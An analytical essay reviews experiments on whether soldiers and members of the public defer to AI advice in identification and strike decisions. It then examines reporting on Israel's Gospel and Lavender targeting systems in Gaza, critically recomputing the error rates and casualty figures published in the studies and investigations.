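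A robot's appearance may matter more when people take instructions from it in an emergency, which is a more social situation than sorting pictures. UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of Holbrook's laboratory, describes later virtual-reality emergencies, such as fires and shootings, in which people followed humanoid robots significantly more often than mechanical ones. In one study, over half of the participants delayed their escape because a robot told them to stay.

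### Nine thousand adults and a little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked who is most likely to defer. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Australia. The samples were representative, except that those from Russia and China included only city dwellers.

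Respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

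After each answer, a "team member" usually offered an identification, and the respondent could change the answer or keep it. The experimenters varied three things at random:

- The adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing".
- The advice was right or wrong.

These combine into eight conditions. In a ninth, the team could not be reached and the first answer stood.

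Respondents changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, including rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, and few people change an answer that an adviser has just confirmed, so the rate in disagreements was probably near 45 percent. The comparable rates in Holbrook's experiments were 58 and 67 percent.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each respondent's background in AI. The score combined factual knowledge, general familiarity (such as having heard about AI in the news) and practical experience (such as programming or using AI applications). Reliance rose with background and then fell. The table gives the predicted chance that a respondent changed an answer after advice from an AI:

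| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The proposed explanation is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it. Those who know a little have seen what it can do but not how it fails, and those who know a lot have seen both.

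The finding is plausible, but the curve is weaker evidence for it than it seems. It plots switching after both right and wrong advice, so a person who accepted only good corrections would count as heavily reliant. There is also little data at its upper end, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. By the published coefficients, the 16 percent for the combined score corresponds to a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, about the highest score anyone achieved, the curve gives roughly 19 percent, close to its starting value.

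Better evidence comes from a separate analysis of switches in which the respondent either corrected a wrong answer or abandoned a right one. Among people who had done badly in practice, corrections made up about half of these switches for those with little background in AI and nearly 70 percent for those with the most. This pattern is consistent with calibrated reliance, but it does not show that learning about AI caused the improvement. Knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned, and people who know a lot about it differ from others in many ways.

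Most respondents were also very poor at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, where guessing would get 50 percent. Since their own judgement was hardly better than the random advice, deferring to it lowered their accuracy very little. With *h* at 0.53 and *m* at 0.5, even someone who switched in half of all disagreements would lose only 1.5 percentage points.

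More skilled respondents were less likely to defer to the AI. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after about 18 percent of its recommendations, compared with over 25 percent among those who got none right. People followed a human adviser more than an AI when the experimenters described both as well tested, but followed the AI more when both were described as untested. They seem to have assumed that even unfinished software is better than a trainee.

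### The same task at West Point

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

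The two groups were alike in age but in little else:

| | Cadets | Public comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Score for background in AI (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Changed answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |

The cadets were more excited about AI than the public was, and also more worried about its dangers. Cadets who disagreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points.

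Kahn and colleagues' main test used the five easier rounds, where respondents could check the advice against the visible features. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI less than half as often as the public, both in the raw figures (3.9 percent of these trials against 9.0 percent) and in a statistical model that accounts for age, sex, practice score, beliefs about AI and background in AI. The model gives 8.3 percent for the cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

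Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when testing was still going on. The public hardly distinguished the two, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference to either group. (These rates are about half those in the table above, and the paper does not explain why, but the cadets come out lower on both counts.)

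Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated reliance, because a well-tested system deserves more trust. In the experiment, though, the adviser described as "well-tested" was wrong as often as the untested one. The result shows that cadets act on what they are told about a system, which protects civilians if the army describes its software honestly. The Patriot crews of 2003 had likewise followed the Army's instruction to trust their system. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures that call for too much trust in an algorithm could cause harm even if no individual operator is biased.

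### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues measure algorithm aversion as a failure to follow correct advice from the AI, but the trial counts suggest that this measure does not capture aversion. The researchers report rates of 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, and conclude that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

According to the text, the analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but the percentages are shares of 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so with five easy rounds each, 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, and 702 members of the public about 1,560. The reported totals are close to these numbers, and would have been about half as large if the researchers had kept only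 the contradictions.

The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258. In those trials, its answer could differ from a cadet's first answer only if the cadet was wrong. That would have happened about 59 times if the cadets were as accurate as in practice, and only about 129 times even if they were guessing. Yet the paper counts 229 cases of algorithm aversion. Most of these must be trials in which the cadet answered correctly, the AI agreed, and the cadet sensibly kept the answer.

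A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly would never need to switch, but would still score about 50 percent for aversion on this measure. The nearly identical rates for cadets and the public are therefore weak evidence of how either group treats good advice, and they do not show that aversion is the more common error.

The true rates might be quite different. If 229 of 258 trials with right advice ended without a switch, about 29 ended with one. Cadets would have given about 59 wrong first answers in those trials, so they would have rejected about half of the AI's good corrections. The same calculation for the public gives a rejection rate of about 80 percent, which would make the cadets better at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. This reconstruction is rough because it assumes that practice accuracy carried over and that exactly half of the advice was right. It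 also implies that the public followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, which is odd and a reason for caution. Confirming the rates would require the trial-by-trial data.

The rates for following wrong advice have the same problem with their denominator, but here the correction strengthens the finding:

| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
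| Trials in which the advice was wrong (the paper's model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials in which the advice was wrong and the first answer right (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The first two rows differ mainly because the model leaves out trials in which the AI was right, not because it adjusts for age or background. The last row divides the reported errors, 20 for the cadets and 143 for the public, by the number of times each group probably had a correct answer it could abandon. Cadets abandoned fewer correct answers even though they had more of them. An estimate of 10 percent would put the cadets level with the more careful doctors in the medical studies described earlier.

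### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the difference, but they did not test the effect of either. Within their sample, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the result does not directly support the knowledge curve. However, they tested only for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a curve.

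Skill is a simpler explanation for the gap between the groups. The cadets were right in 77 percent of practice rounds, so they had good reason to trust themselves, while the public was close to guessing. The gap remains large when the model includes the practice score. But a score from five rounds with two possible answers is a crude measure of ability, since someone guessing would get four or five right almost one time in five. Some of the effect of skill could therefore appear in the results as an effect of being a West Point cadet.

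The timing of the surveys also complicates the comparison, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. But people's willingness to trust a machine's advice might still have changed. Asking the public the same questions again would resolve this cheaply.

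The comparison is also between cadets at one American academy and young adults from nine countries. It supports the claim that these cadets resisted bad advice better than young adults in general, but it is weaker evidence that a course on AI would have the same effect on serving soldiers.

### What the experiments leave out

Because the advice in all three experiments was random, a participant who ignored every recommendation would have committed no errors of commission and lost little by it. With a good system, rejecting correct advice can cause more errors than following incorrect advice. Suppose a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time works with a machine that is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, only the machine is right in about 22 and only the cadet in about 4. If the cadet rejects half of the machine's good corrections, about 11 errors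 remain, while following a tenth of the bad ones adds fewer than one.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated recognition system that was right more than 90 percent of the time. The help made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the system alone because they overruled many of its correct decisions and missed its errors. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searching for undersea threats used a tool that marked possible targets. They relied on it roughly as much as its accuracy warranted, but it did not improve their detection at times of day when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying for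 soldiers on long shifts.

No decision in the three main experiments could kill anyone, and the cadets stood to gain a tenth of a percent of their course points. Higher stakes could make people check more carefully, or lead them to share responsibility with a machine. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of a study that found strong algorithm aversion in strike decisions, especially where collateral damage could be high. Stress and fatigue may instead make people rely more on the machine, but none of the three experiments imposed much of either. The aircraft task had a time limit of a few seconds, but no gun battle and no superior officer waiting. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) describes a virtual-reality drone task that comes closer to time pressure, with advice that is 90 percent accurate but arrives about a second late.

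Participants also had to give their own answer before they heard any advice. That is good experimental practice, and it would probably be good practice in a targeting cell. But a participant who had just answered "civilian" had to visibly change that answer to follow the machine, which an analyst doesn't have to do when the screen already shows a box labelled "military vehicle". The experiments may therefore understate how often people defer to software that presents its answer first.

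None of the three studies tested errors of omission. An adviser gave advice in nearly every round, and in the rounds of the aircraft task where it gave none, respondents could not revise their answers. The studies therefore could not show whether people stop looking for civilians when the software has flagged none. Omission errors may be the larger danger, since students with a computer aid in the 1999 flight experiment often missed events that the computer failed to announce.

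## Experiments with soldiers who decide whether to strike

Once a target has been identified, the person who approves a strike still has to weigh how reliable the intelligence is, how much the target matters and how many civilians may die. Three research teams have tested how military personnel treat AI in such decisions. Israeli soldiers approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from software than when it came from human officers. Australian cadets took little notice of software labels on a video. American officers said they would trust an AI system less if it killed more civilians or worked without human control.

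Nobody in these studies seems to have deferred blindly to a machine. But only the Australian experiment had a right answer to compare the decisions with, and the cadets in it often shot unarmed people.

### A replica of a real targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel for *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). Participants used a replica of the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting.

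In the University of Haifa project *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence on a target in a simulated scenario, provided by either an AI tool or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether soldiers would defer more to the AI because it seems objective, or less because of its limits and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its errors.

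Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when an automated system did, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Because the sample is large, the abstract's "strong evidence" of algorithm aversion could reflect a small effect. If the two experiments were about equal in size and each compared two groups of about 500 people, a gap of about six percentage points would be statistically significant.

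Men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary were more likely to approve the strike, according to a reader of the paper who commented on Schneier's post about it. If so, who gets attacked depends partly on the officer on duty, whatever the source of the intelligence. Another commenter wondered whether the soldiers behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The doubt is reasonable, since Israeli soldiers probably knew of the controversy over AI targeting in Gaza, and some may have wanted to appear careful.

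### Fewer approvals can be better or worse decisions

The experiments measured how often people approve a strike when the source is a machine, which shows their preference but not their accuracy. Measuring accuracy would also require knowing which strikes were right, and an invented scenario usually contains no such fact. For example, if the screen describes a man as a militant commander, there is no real man to check the description against.

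Suppose that officers review 100 proposed targets, of which 80 are military and 20 are civilian homes that someone has mislabelled. They approve 70 when they believe a human analyst proposed the targets, and 55 when they believe software did. The same gap of 15 could come about in very different ways:

| Source, and whom the officers refuse | Military targets approved | Civilian homes approved |
|---|---|---|
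| Analyst, refusals at random | 56 | 14 |
| Software, refusals mostly of civilian homes | 52 | 3 |
| Software, refusals at random | 44 | 11 |
| Software, extra refusals only of military targets | 41 | 14 |

Distrust of the software saves most of the families in the second row, with little disadvantage to the force, but saves nobody in the last row. An experimenter who counted only approvals would report the same aversion in all three software rows.

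Whether a choice shows automation bias or algorithm aversion depends on how accurate the machine is, but *Black Box Warfare* compares trust in a machine with trust in a human analyst. People can trust a machine less than an analyst and still trust it too much. In the third row, the officers are averse to the software by the experiment's measure, yet they approve attacks on 11 of the 20 civilian homes. They may also trust the analyst too much, as the strike cell in Kabul put too much trust in its own reading of the drone video.

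A soldier who has seen good analysts and heard of bad software can rationally treat their reports differently, because the source of a report is itself evidence. Even if both groups saw otherwise identical evidence, a gap between them would show prejudice against the machine only if participants had reason to think the two sources equally reliable.

The wider gap at high collateral damage also has more than one possible explanation. An officer might accept up to 10 expected civilian deaths to hit a certain target, and lower that limit in proportion to any doubt about the identification. If the officer is 90 percent sure of an analyst's identification and 80 percent sure of the software's, the limits are 9 and 8 deaths. The officer would then approve both strikes at 2 expected deaths, but only the analyst's at 8.5. A small, constant difference in trust would therefore produce a gap only where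 many civilians are at risk, even if the officer had no particular aversion to machines.

But there may be such a dread. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists reasons for rejecting algorithms that have little to do with accuracy, including a wish to keep control and moral or emotional qualms. A soldier might refuse to let software choose who dies even if it made fewer mistakes. Better software would not change that soldier's mind, though it should persuade someone who refuses because they doubt its accuracy. Researchers cannot distinguish these motives using approval counts alone.

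The study only partly supports its claim against "widespread fears of automation bias". It is good evidence against the fear that soldiers treat a machine's output as more objective than a colleague's, and Shereshevsky is right that legal scholars have often assumed this without data. It is much weaker evidence on whether soldiers check a machine's targets well enough to catch its mistakes. Shereshevsky is more careful than the abstract and calls it a single study with clear limitations.

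### What an explanation does to approval

Explainable AI is software that displays the grounds for its recommendations. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky conclude that such features reduce aversion and lead people to evaluate the software's advice more thoughtfully. According to the first commenter on Schneier's post, the scenarios in the second experiment listed three pieces of source data. If participants saw explanations only there, the comparison is partly between two experiments, and other differences between them could have contributed to the change.

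It is also unclear whether closing the gap is good for civilians. In the example above, suppose an explanation raises approval of the software's targets from 55 to 70. If it is equally persuasive for military targets and civilian homes, the officers approve 14 homes instead of 11. The explanation helps only if it makes people better at telling military targets from homes. To test this, an experimenter would have to attach explanations to both right and wrong recommendations and count how many of the wrong ones people reject.

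The Kabul strike is a reason to doubt that explanations help reviewers catch errors, because each new detail about bags and jugs made a false theory more convincing. An explanation is more likely to expose an error if it includes something the reviewer can check, such as the date of an image or the name of the source, than if it only offers a claim they can't check, such as "matches the movements of known suspects."

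Some evidence suggests that explanations can improve accuracy. National Intelligence University (2023) reports an experiment in which experienced professionals did better at cognitive tasks when the AI agent's recommendations were easier to explain. Yet people who rated themselves as experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-rated non-experts were more likely to accept recommendations that looked different each time, which is not a good reason to accept them. The recommendations concerned user interface settings, so the result may not apply to air strikes.

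### Australian cadets at a remote gun

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested software that puts a box and a label on objects in a camera image. Their participants were 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. A 2023 pilot study had suggested that labels had some influence, and the researchers wanted a more controlled test. They report the results in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

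Each cadet played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets were told that civilians in the area also carried weapons, and were ordered to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each cadet then watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds, using a mouse to aim a crosshair and clicking to shoot.

In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Each clip had a correct label, a wrong label or no label. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot someone with a rifle or gun and to spare someone with a camera or phone.

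Labels made no significant difference among the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 cadets. The labels still had no significant effect:

| Share of decisions that were correct | Clear clips | Blurred clips |
|---|---|---|
| All clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
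| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The text assigns the last three rows to the series with the camera, but they average out to the totals for all clips, so they seem to cover both.)

Dobos and colleagues argue that the result challenges both optimists and pessimists, who assume that soldiers will pay attention to the software. That conclusion is fair for these labels, which gave the cadets little reason to pay attention. The cadets had been told in the briefing that the labels could be wrong, and about half the labels that appeared were wrong. Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the software after its first visible mistake. Ignoring it was sensible, as it was to ignore the random advice in the earlier experiments on identification.

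The sample was also small. If cadets would judge a blurred clip from the camera series correctly half the time, the published estimate is compatible with correct labels changing their accuracy by anything from a drop of about 11 percentage points to a gain of 17. The experiment could easily have missed a ten-point effect, which would matter a great deal at a checkpoint.

### Whom the cadets shot

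The cadets' own errors are more alarming than the labels' lack of effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues see a tendency to hesitate before shooting. They report that, in the clear clips, cadets were right 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 percent of the time when they should have shot. Their other figures suggest the opposite tendency.

The two percentages make sense as shares of the decisions that cadets took: 96.1 percent of decisions to hold fire were right, and 68.9 percent of decisions to shoot. They can produce the overall score of 77.6 percent only if cadets fired in about 68 percent of the clips. For every 100 clear clips, that gives:

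- 68 shots, of which 21 were at a person with a camera or phone
- 32 decisions to hold fire, of which about one spared an armed attacker

If half of the clips showed a weapon, as the design implies, the cadets fired far too readily. The researchers' statistical model points to the same conclusion, implying that cadets shot the person with the camera about 70 percent of the time in the clear clips and about 85 percent in the blurred ones. The researchers deliberately chose an oddly shaped camera because soldiers do meet unfamiliar objects. Cadets made this mistake much less often when the person held a phone.

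A label that read "camera" and was nearly always right might have prevented many of the 21 wrong shots if the cadets had believed it, but they might not have. They were confident in their decisions even when they were wrong, and more confident about the blurred clips than the clear ones. They also tended to rate a label as helpful when it matched their own judgement. Under these conditions, a soldier who relies on personal judgement, as critics of military AI often want, can be a serious danger to civilians.

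The experiment therefore measures accuracy, which *Black Box Warfare* does not, but it tests how cadets respond to unreliable software. For future work, the researchers propose labels that are right 80 percent of the time, which would be more informative because ignoring them would reduce accuracy.

### What makes American officers trust AI

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future US generals and admirals. He used a conjoint experiment, a method from market research (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each respondent rates several descriptions of a product whose features vary at random, and the analyst works out how much each feature changes the rating.

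Here the product was a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war against an equal adversary. Nine features varied, and each officer rated nine versions on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko converted the scale to run from 0 to 1:

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths rise from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
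| Precision rises from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy replaces shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation replaces no regulation | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection replaces strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission rises from medium to high | +0.05 |

Trust also depended on how many soldiers the technology saved, but not on whether it operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had it. One officer distrusted "any system that can cause 1k–2k civilian casualties to save 0–2 soldiers", but would accept civilian deaths if at least as many US soldiers survived. Another wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable.

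Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that soldiers uncritically defer to machines. They do show that the officers have clear and mostly sensible standards. The answers were also fairly stable, and officers who saw the same scenario twice gave the same rating 87 percent of the time. But the officers were rating a system after reading how precise it was and how many civilians it had killed, and none of them had to decide on a target. Real users often don't know how precise a system is, and may never learn how many civilians it has killed.

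Stated trust also predicts behaviour poorly. The students in the 1999 flight experiment underestimated their computer's reliability but still obeyed most of its false prompts. An officer who reports distrusting autonomous weapons in a survey could also obey false prompts late at night with many targets waiting. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the stresses of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep, and that it cannot show how trust changes over time.

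### One decision or a month of them

Raji (2025) warns in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the design of an experiment can induce biases that change the measured effect of a machine's advice. The studies of soldiers differ from a long air campaign in at least three ways that could matter.

Pace is the most obvious difference between the experiments and combat. Some Australian cadets complained that the 20-second clips were too slow to create urgency, and the researchers thought this might have reduced reliance on the labels. In the war against Iran, US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a *Washington Post* report that Georgia Tech (2026) quotes. One person checking them one after another would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty people on duty at all times would have had almost half an hour for each, and staff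 could have prepared many of the targets in advance. It is hard to judge from the number of strikes how carefully targets were checked without knowing how many people checked them.

Repetition may matter more. Someone who sees a handful of scenarios brings fresh attention to each. The artillery targeter whom Manson describes was sceptical of Maven at first but later clicked "accept" again and again. That is one anecdote, but a single-session experiment cannot detect this kind of change. Soldiers could begin a campaign with the aversion that Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky measured and lose it by the third week.

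Trust in the software could also fall over time, as it did among the Australian cadets once they noticed that it had made a mistake. They could see the mistake because the object was on the screen next to its label. But an officer who approves a strike on a wrongly labelled house may see only an explosion, and so may never learn to trust the software less.

The third difference is the organisation around the person. A participant in an experiment can refuse a strike without consequences. In a campaign, a commander may be waiting for targets, and superiors may have told staff to accept the system's output. Soldiers who would rather trust an analyst can still approve a machine's targets quickly if their orders allow it and their workload requires it. This is one way to reconcile *Black Box Warfare* with the report by the Israeli magazine *+972*, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used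 AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, that officers spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation.

Real stakes could instead make soldiers rely less on the software. Participants were most reluctant to rely on it when many civilians might die, and they might be more careful with a real family than with a fictional one. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger, and the answer probably varies between units.

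### What a field study would need to record

An army that uses such software could answer most of these questions from its own records, if it kept the right ones. For each recommendation, whether or not it led to a strike, it would need:

- the reviewer's own judgement before the machine's answer appeared, since otherwise nobody can tell agreement from deference
- the machine's recommendation, its stated confidence and the evidence on the screen
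- the decision, the time it took, the files that the reviewer opened and the reason for any refusal
- the hour of the shift, the number of earlier decisions that day and any target quota
- the truth about the target, from investigators who do not know what the reviewer decided

The last item is the hardest and most important. Investigators would have to examine refused targets as well as approved ones, because a refusal may have spared a family or let an attacker go. They would also have to choose cases at random instead of starting from complaints.

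The required sample sizes are manageable for a large campaign. If 10 percent of approved targets were wrong, a random sample of about 400 would estimate that rate to within three percentage points. Investigators would need nearly 700 cases from each week to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent between the first week and the fourth. But many sites would be in enemy territory, and a force has little incentive to look for its own mistakes.

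A cheaper method would use old cases in which the truth later came out. In a long exercise, trainers could mix these cases into the queue of a working targeting cell, attribute each one at random to an analyst or a program, and vary the explanations. They could then compare how many known civilian homes the cell approved in the first hour and in the fiftieth. The West Point study also scored cadets against known answers, but it used pictures of aircraft and a single session. The exercise would show whether soldiers who distrust a machine also catch its mistakes, and whether they still do so when tired, though it would not reproduce the fear of a real attack.

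## Target recommendation systems in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to recommend buildings and people for attack on a scale no experiment has reproduced. The war began after militants led by Hamas killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 Palestinian deaths (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*). Israeli officers' accounts and later reporting put more weight on commanders' decisions about how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill and how many targets they wanted than on automation bias. Officers have also described approving the software's targets in seconds, which may reflect automation bias.

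### How Gospel and Lavender work

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends places as targets, such as buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers. A December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation (reprinted in the NZ Herald) describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One algorithm, which the military trained to spot a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets, cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank". +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reports that Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

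*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that the Lavender system gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another militant group.

Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. The software receives data on a few confirmed militants and a large population whose status is unknown. It then scores everyone by how closely their data resemble the confirmed militants' data, so a militant's brother or a policeman can also score highly.

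Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant reportedly raises a person's score, as does frequently changing phones or addresses. These changes are weak evidence in a war. By the end of November 2023, 1.7 million of Gaza's 2.3 million people had fled their homes. If the software still counted a new address as suspicious, it could have raised the scores of most civilians.

For an alleged junior militant, the officers described roughly this path from a score to a strike:

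1. Threshold. Officers chose a minimum score, and everyone above it became a potential target.
2. Human check. An officer confirmed that the person was a man, for example from his voice, because the army assumed that the armed wings had no women.
3. Location. Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when the man entered his family's home.
4. Weapon. The army chose unguided bombs, which are cheap but can bring down a whole house.
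5. Casualty estimate. Officers compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with a fixed limit.
6. Strike. Aircraft bombed the house, usually at night. On several occasions the man was not inside, because nobody had checked again.

Software also supplied some of the casualty estimates. One soldier told the *Post* about a program that his unit used for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast, estimated from this how many people were present, and divided that estimate by the number who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 percent or less, a green light appeared and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

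Suppose 2,000 phones connect in a district of 10,000 residents. The system would estimate that 20 percent of residents remain and show a green light. If half the people still there are children without phones or adults with flat batteries, the true figure is 40 percent. A district average also cannot show that forty relatives have gathered in one house. A commander who bombs a full building because of a wrong green light makes an error of commission.

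### The allegations and the Israeli reply

The replies in the table come from the IDF's 2024 statement to the *Guardian* and from IDF (2024), a longer explanation of both tools. The military last updated that explanation in October 2026.

| Allegation | Who makes it | The IDF's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four anonymous officers | Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and does not list people eligible for attack |
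| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | One anonymous senior officer, "B.", describing his own work | An analyst must examine every target independently, and an authorised officer must approve it |
| Users knew that about 10 percent of those marked were not militants | B. and other anonymous officers | No figure, but the tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors |
| The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two anonymous officers | Commanders assess each strike individually and set no limits by category |
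| The army routinely chose to bomb suspects at home with their families | Several anonymous officers | The IDF rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |

The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, so its statements and the officers' accounts of what they did could both be accurate if units broke or suspended the rules.

In a 2023 lecture, the head of the army's data science centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said in footage Abraham obtained. Three people familiar with the systems also described Lavender's scores to the *Post*. The IDF's statement to the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to try to predict whether a person is a terrorist is therefore hard to believe. The scoring is much better established than the 20-second and 10 percent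 figures, which rest on anonymous testimony.

The witnesses have a reason to hide their names, since describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. But according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, nobody can fully judge their claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

The *Post* spoke to more than a dozen people and found that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction at all, and at certain times the only check was that the target was male. One person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war but objected that "they sometimes cut all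 the work". So B.'s account probably describes some units at some times, and his 20 seconds should not be applied to every approval.

Abraham's witnesses also disagree about timing. The army reportedly gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But an officer called "E." said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and ended mainly because the army wanted to save bombs. Another said officers began tracking tens of thousands of people some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, the period of automatic approval was short, and many early strikes on junior militants came before it.

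*NAZA*, a 2026 film by Abraham and Rachel Szor, uses testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The film has more witnesses than the original investigation, but it is not fully independent confirmation because it also draws on earlier reporting and shares an author with that investigation.

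### What a 10 percent error rate implies

The error rate comes from a check that intelligence staff made before the blanket approval. They examined several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The 10 percent is therefore a share of the people flagged, which makes the first calculation simple:

0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700 people wrongly marked

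A post from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, also concludes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Because the sample was small, the estimate is imprecise. If staff checked 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 misidentified people.

Lavender's error rate was probably above 10 percent when its list was longest. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972. A list of 37,000 names that was 90 percent correct would contain 33,300 militants. Even if Lavender had found every member of Hamas, at least 3,300 of those militants would have to be members of Islamic Jihad. It seems more likely that the sample behind the 90 percent figure came from a shorter and more accurate list, although the estimate of 30,000 may also have been too low.

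The sample check may have missed further errors because of how staff defined a correct answer. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included some civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of an operative, they would have counted the system as correct when it flagged a civil defence worker.

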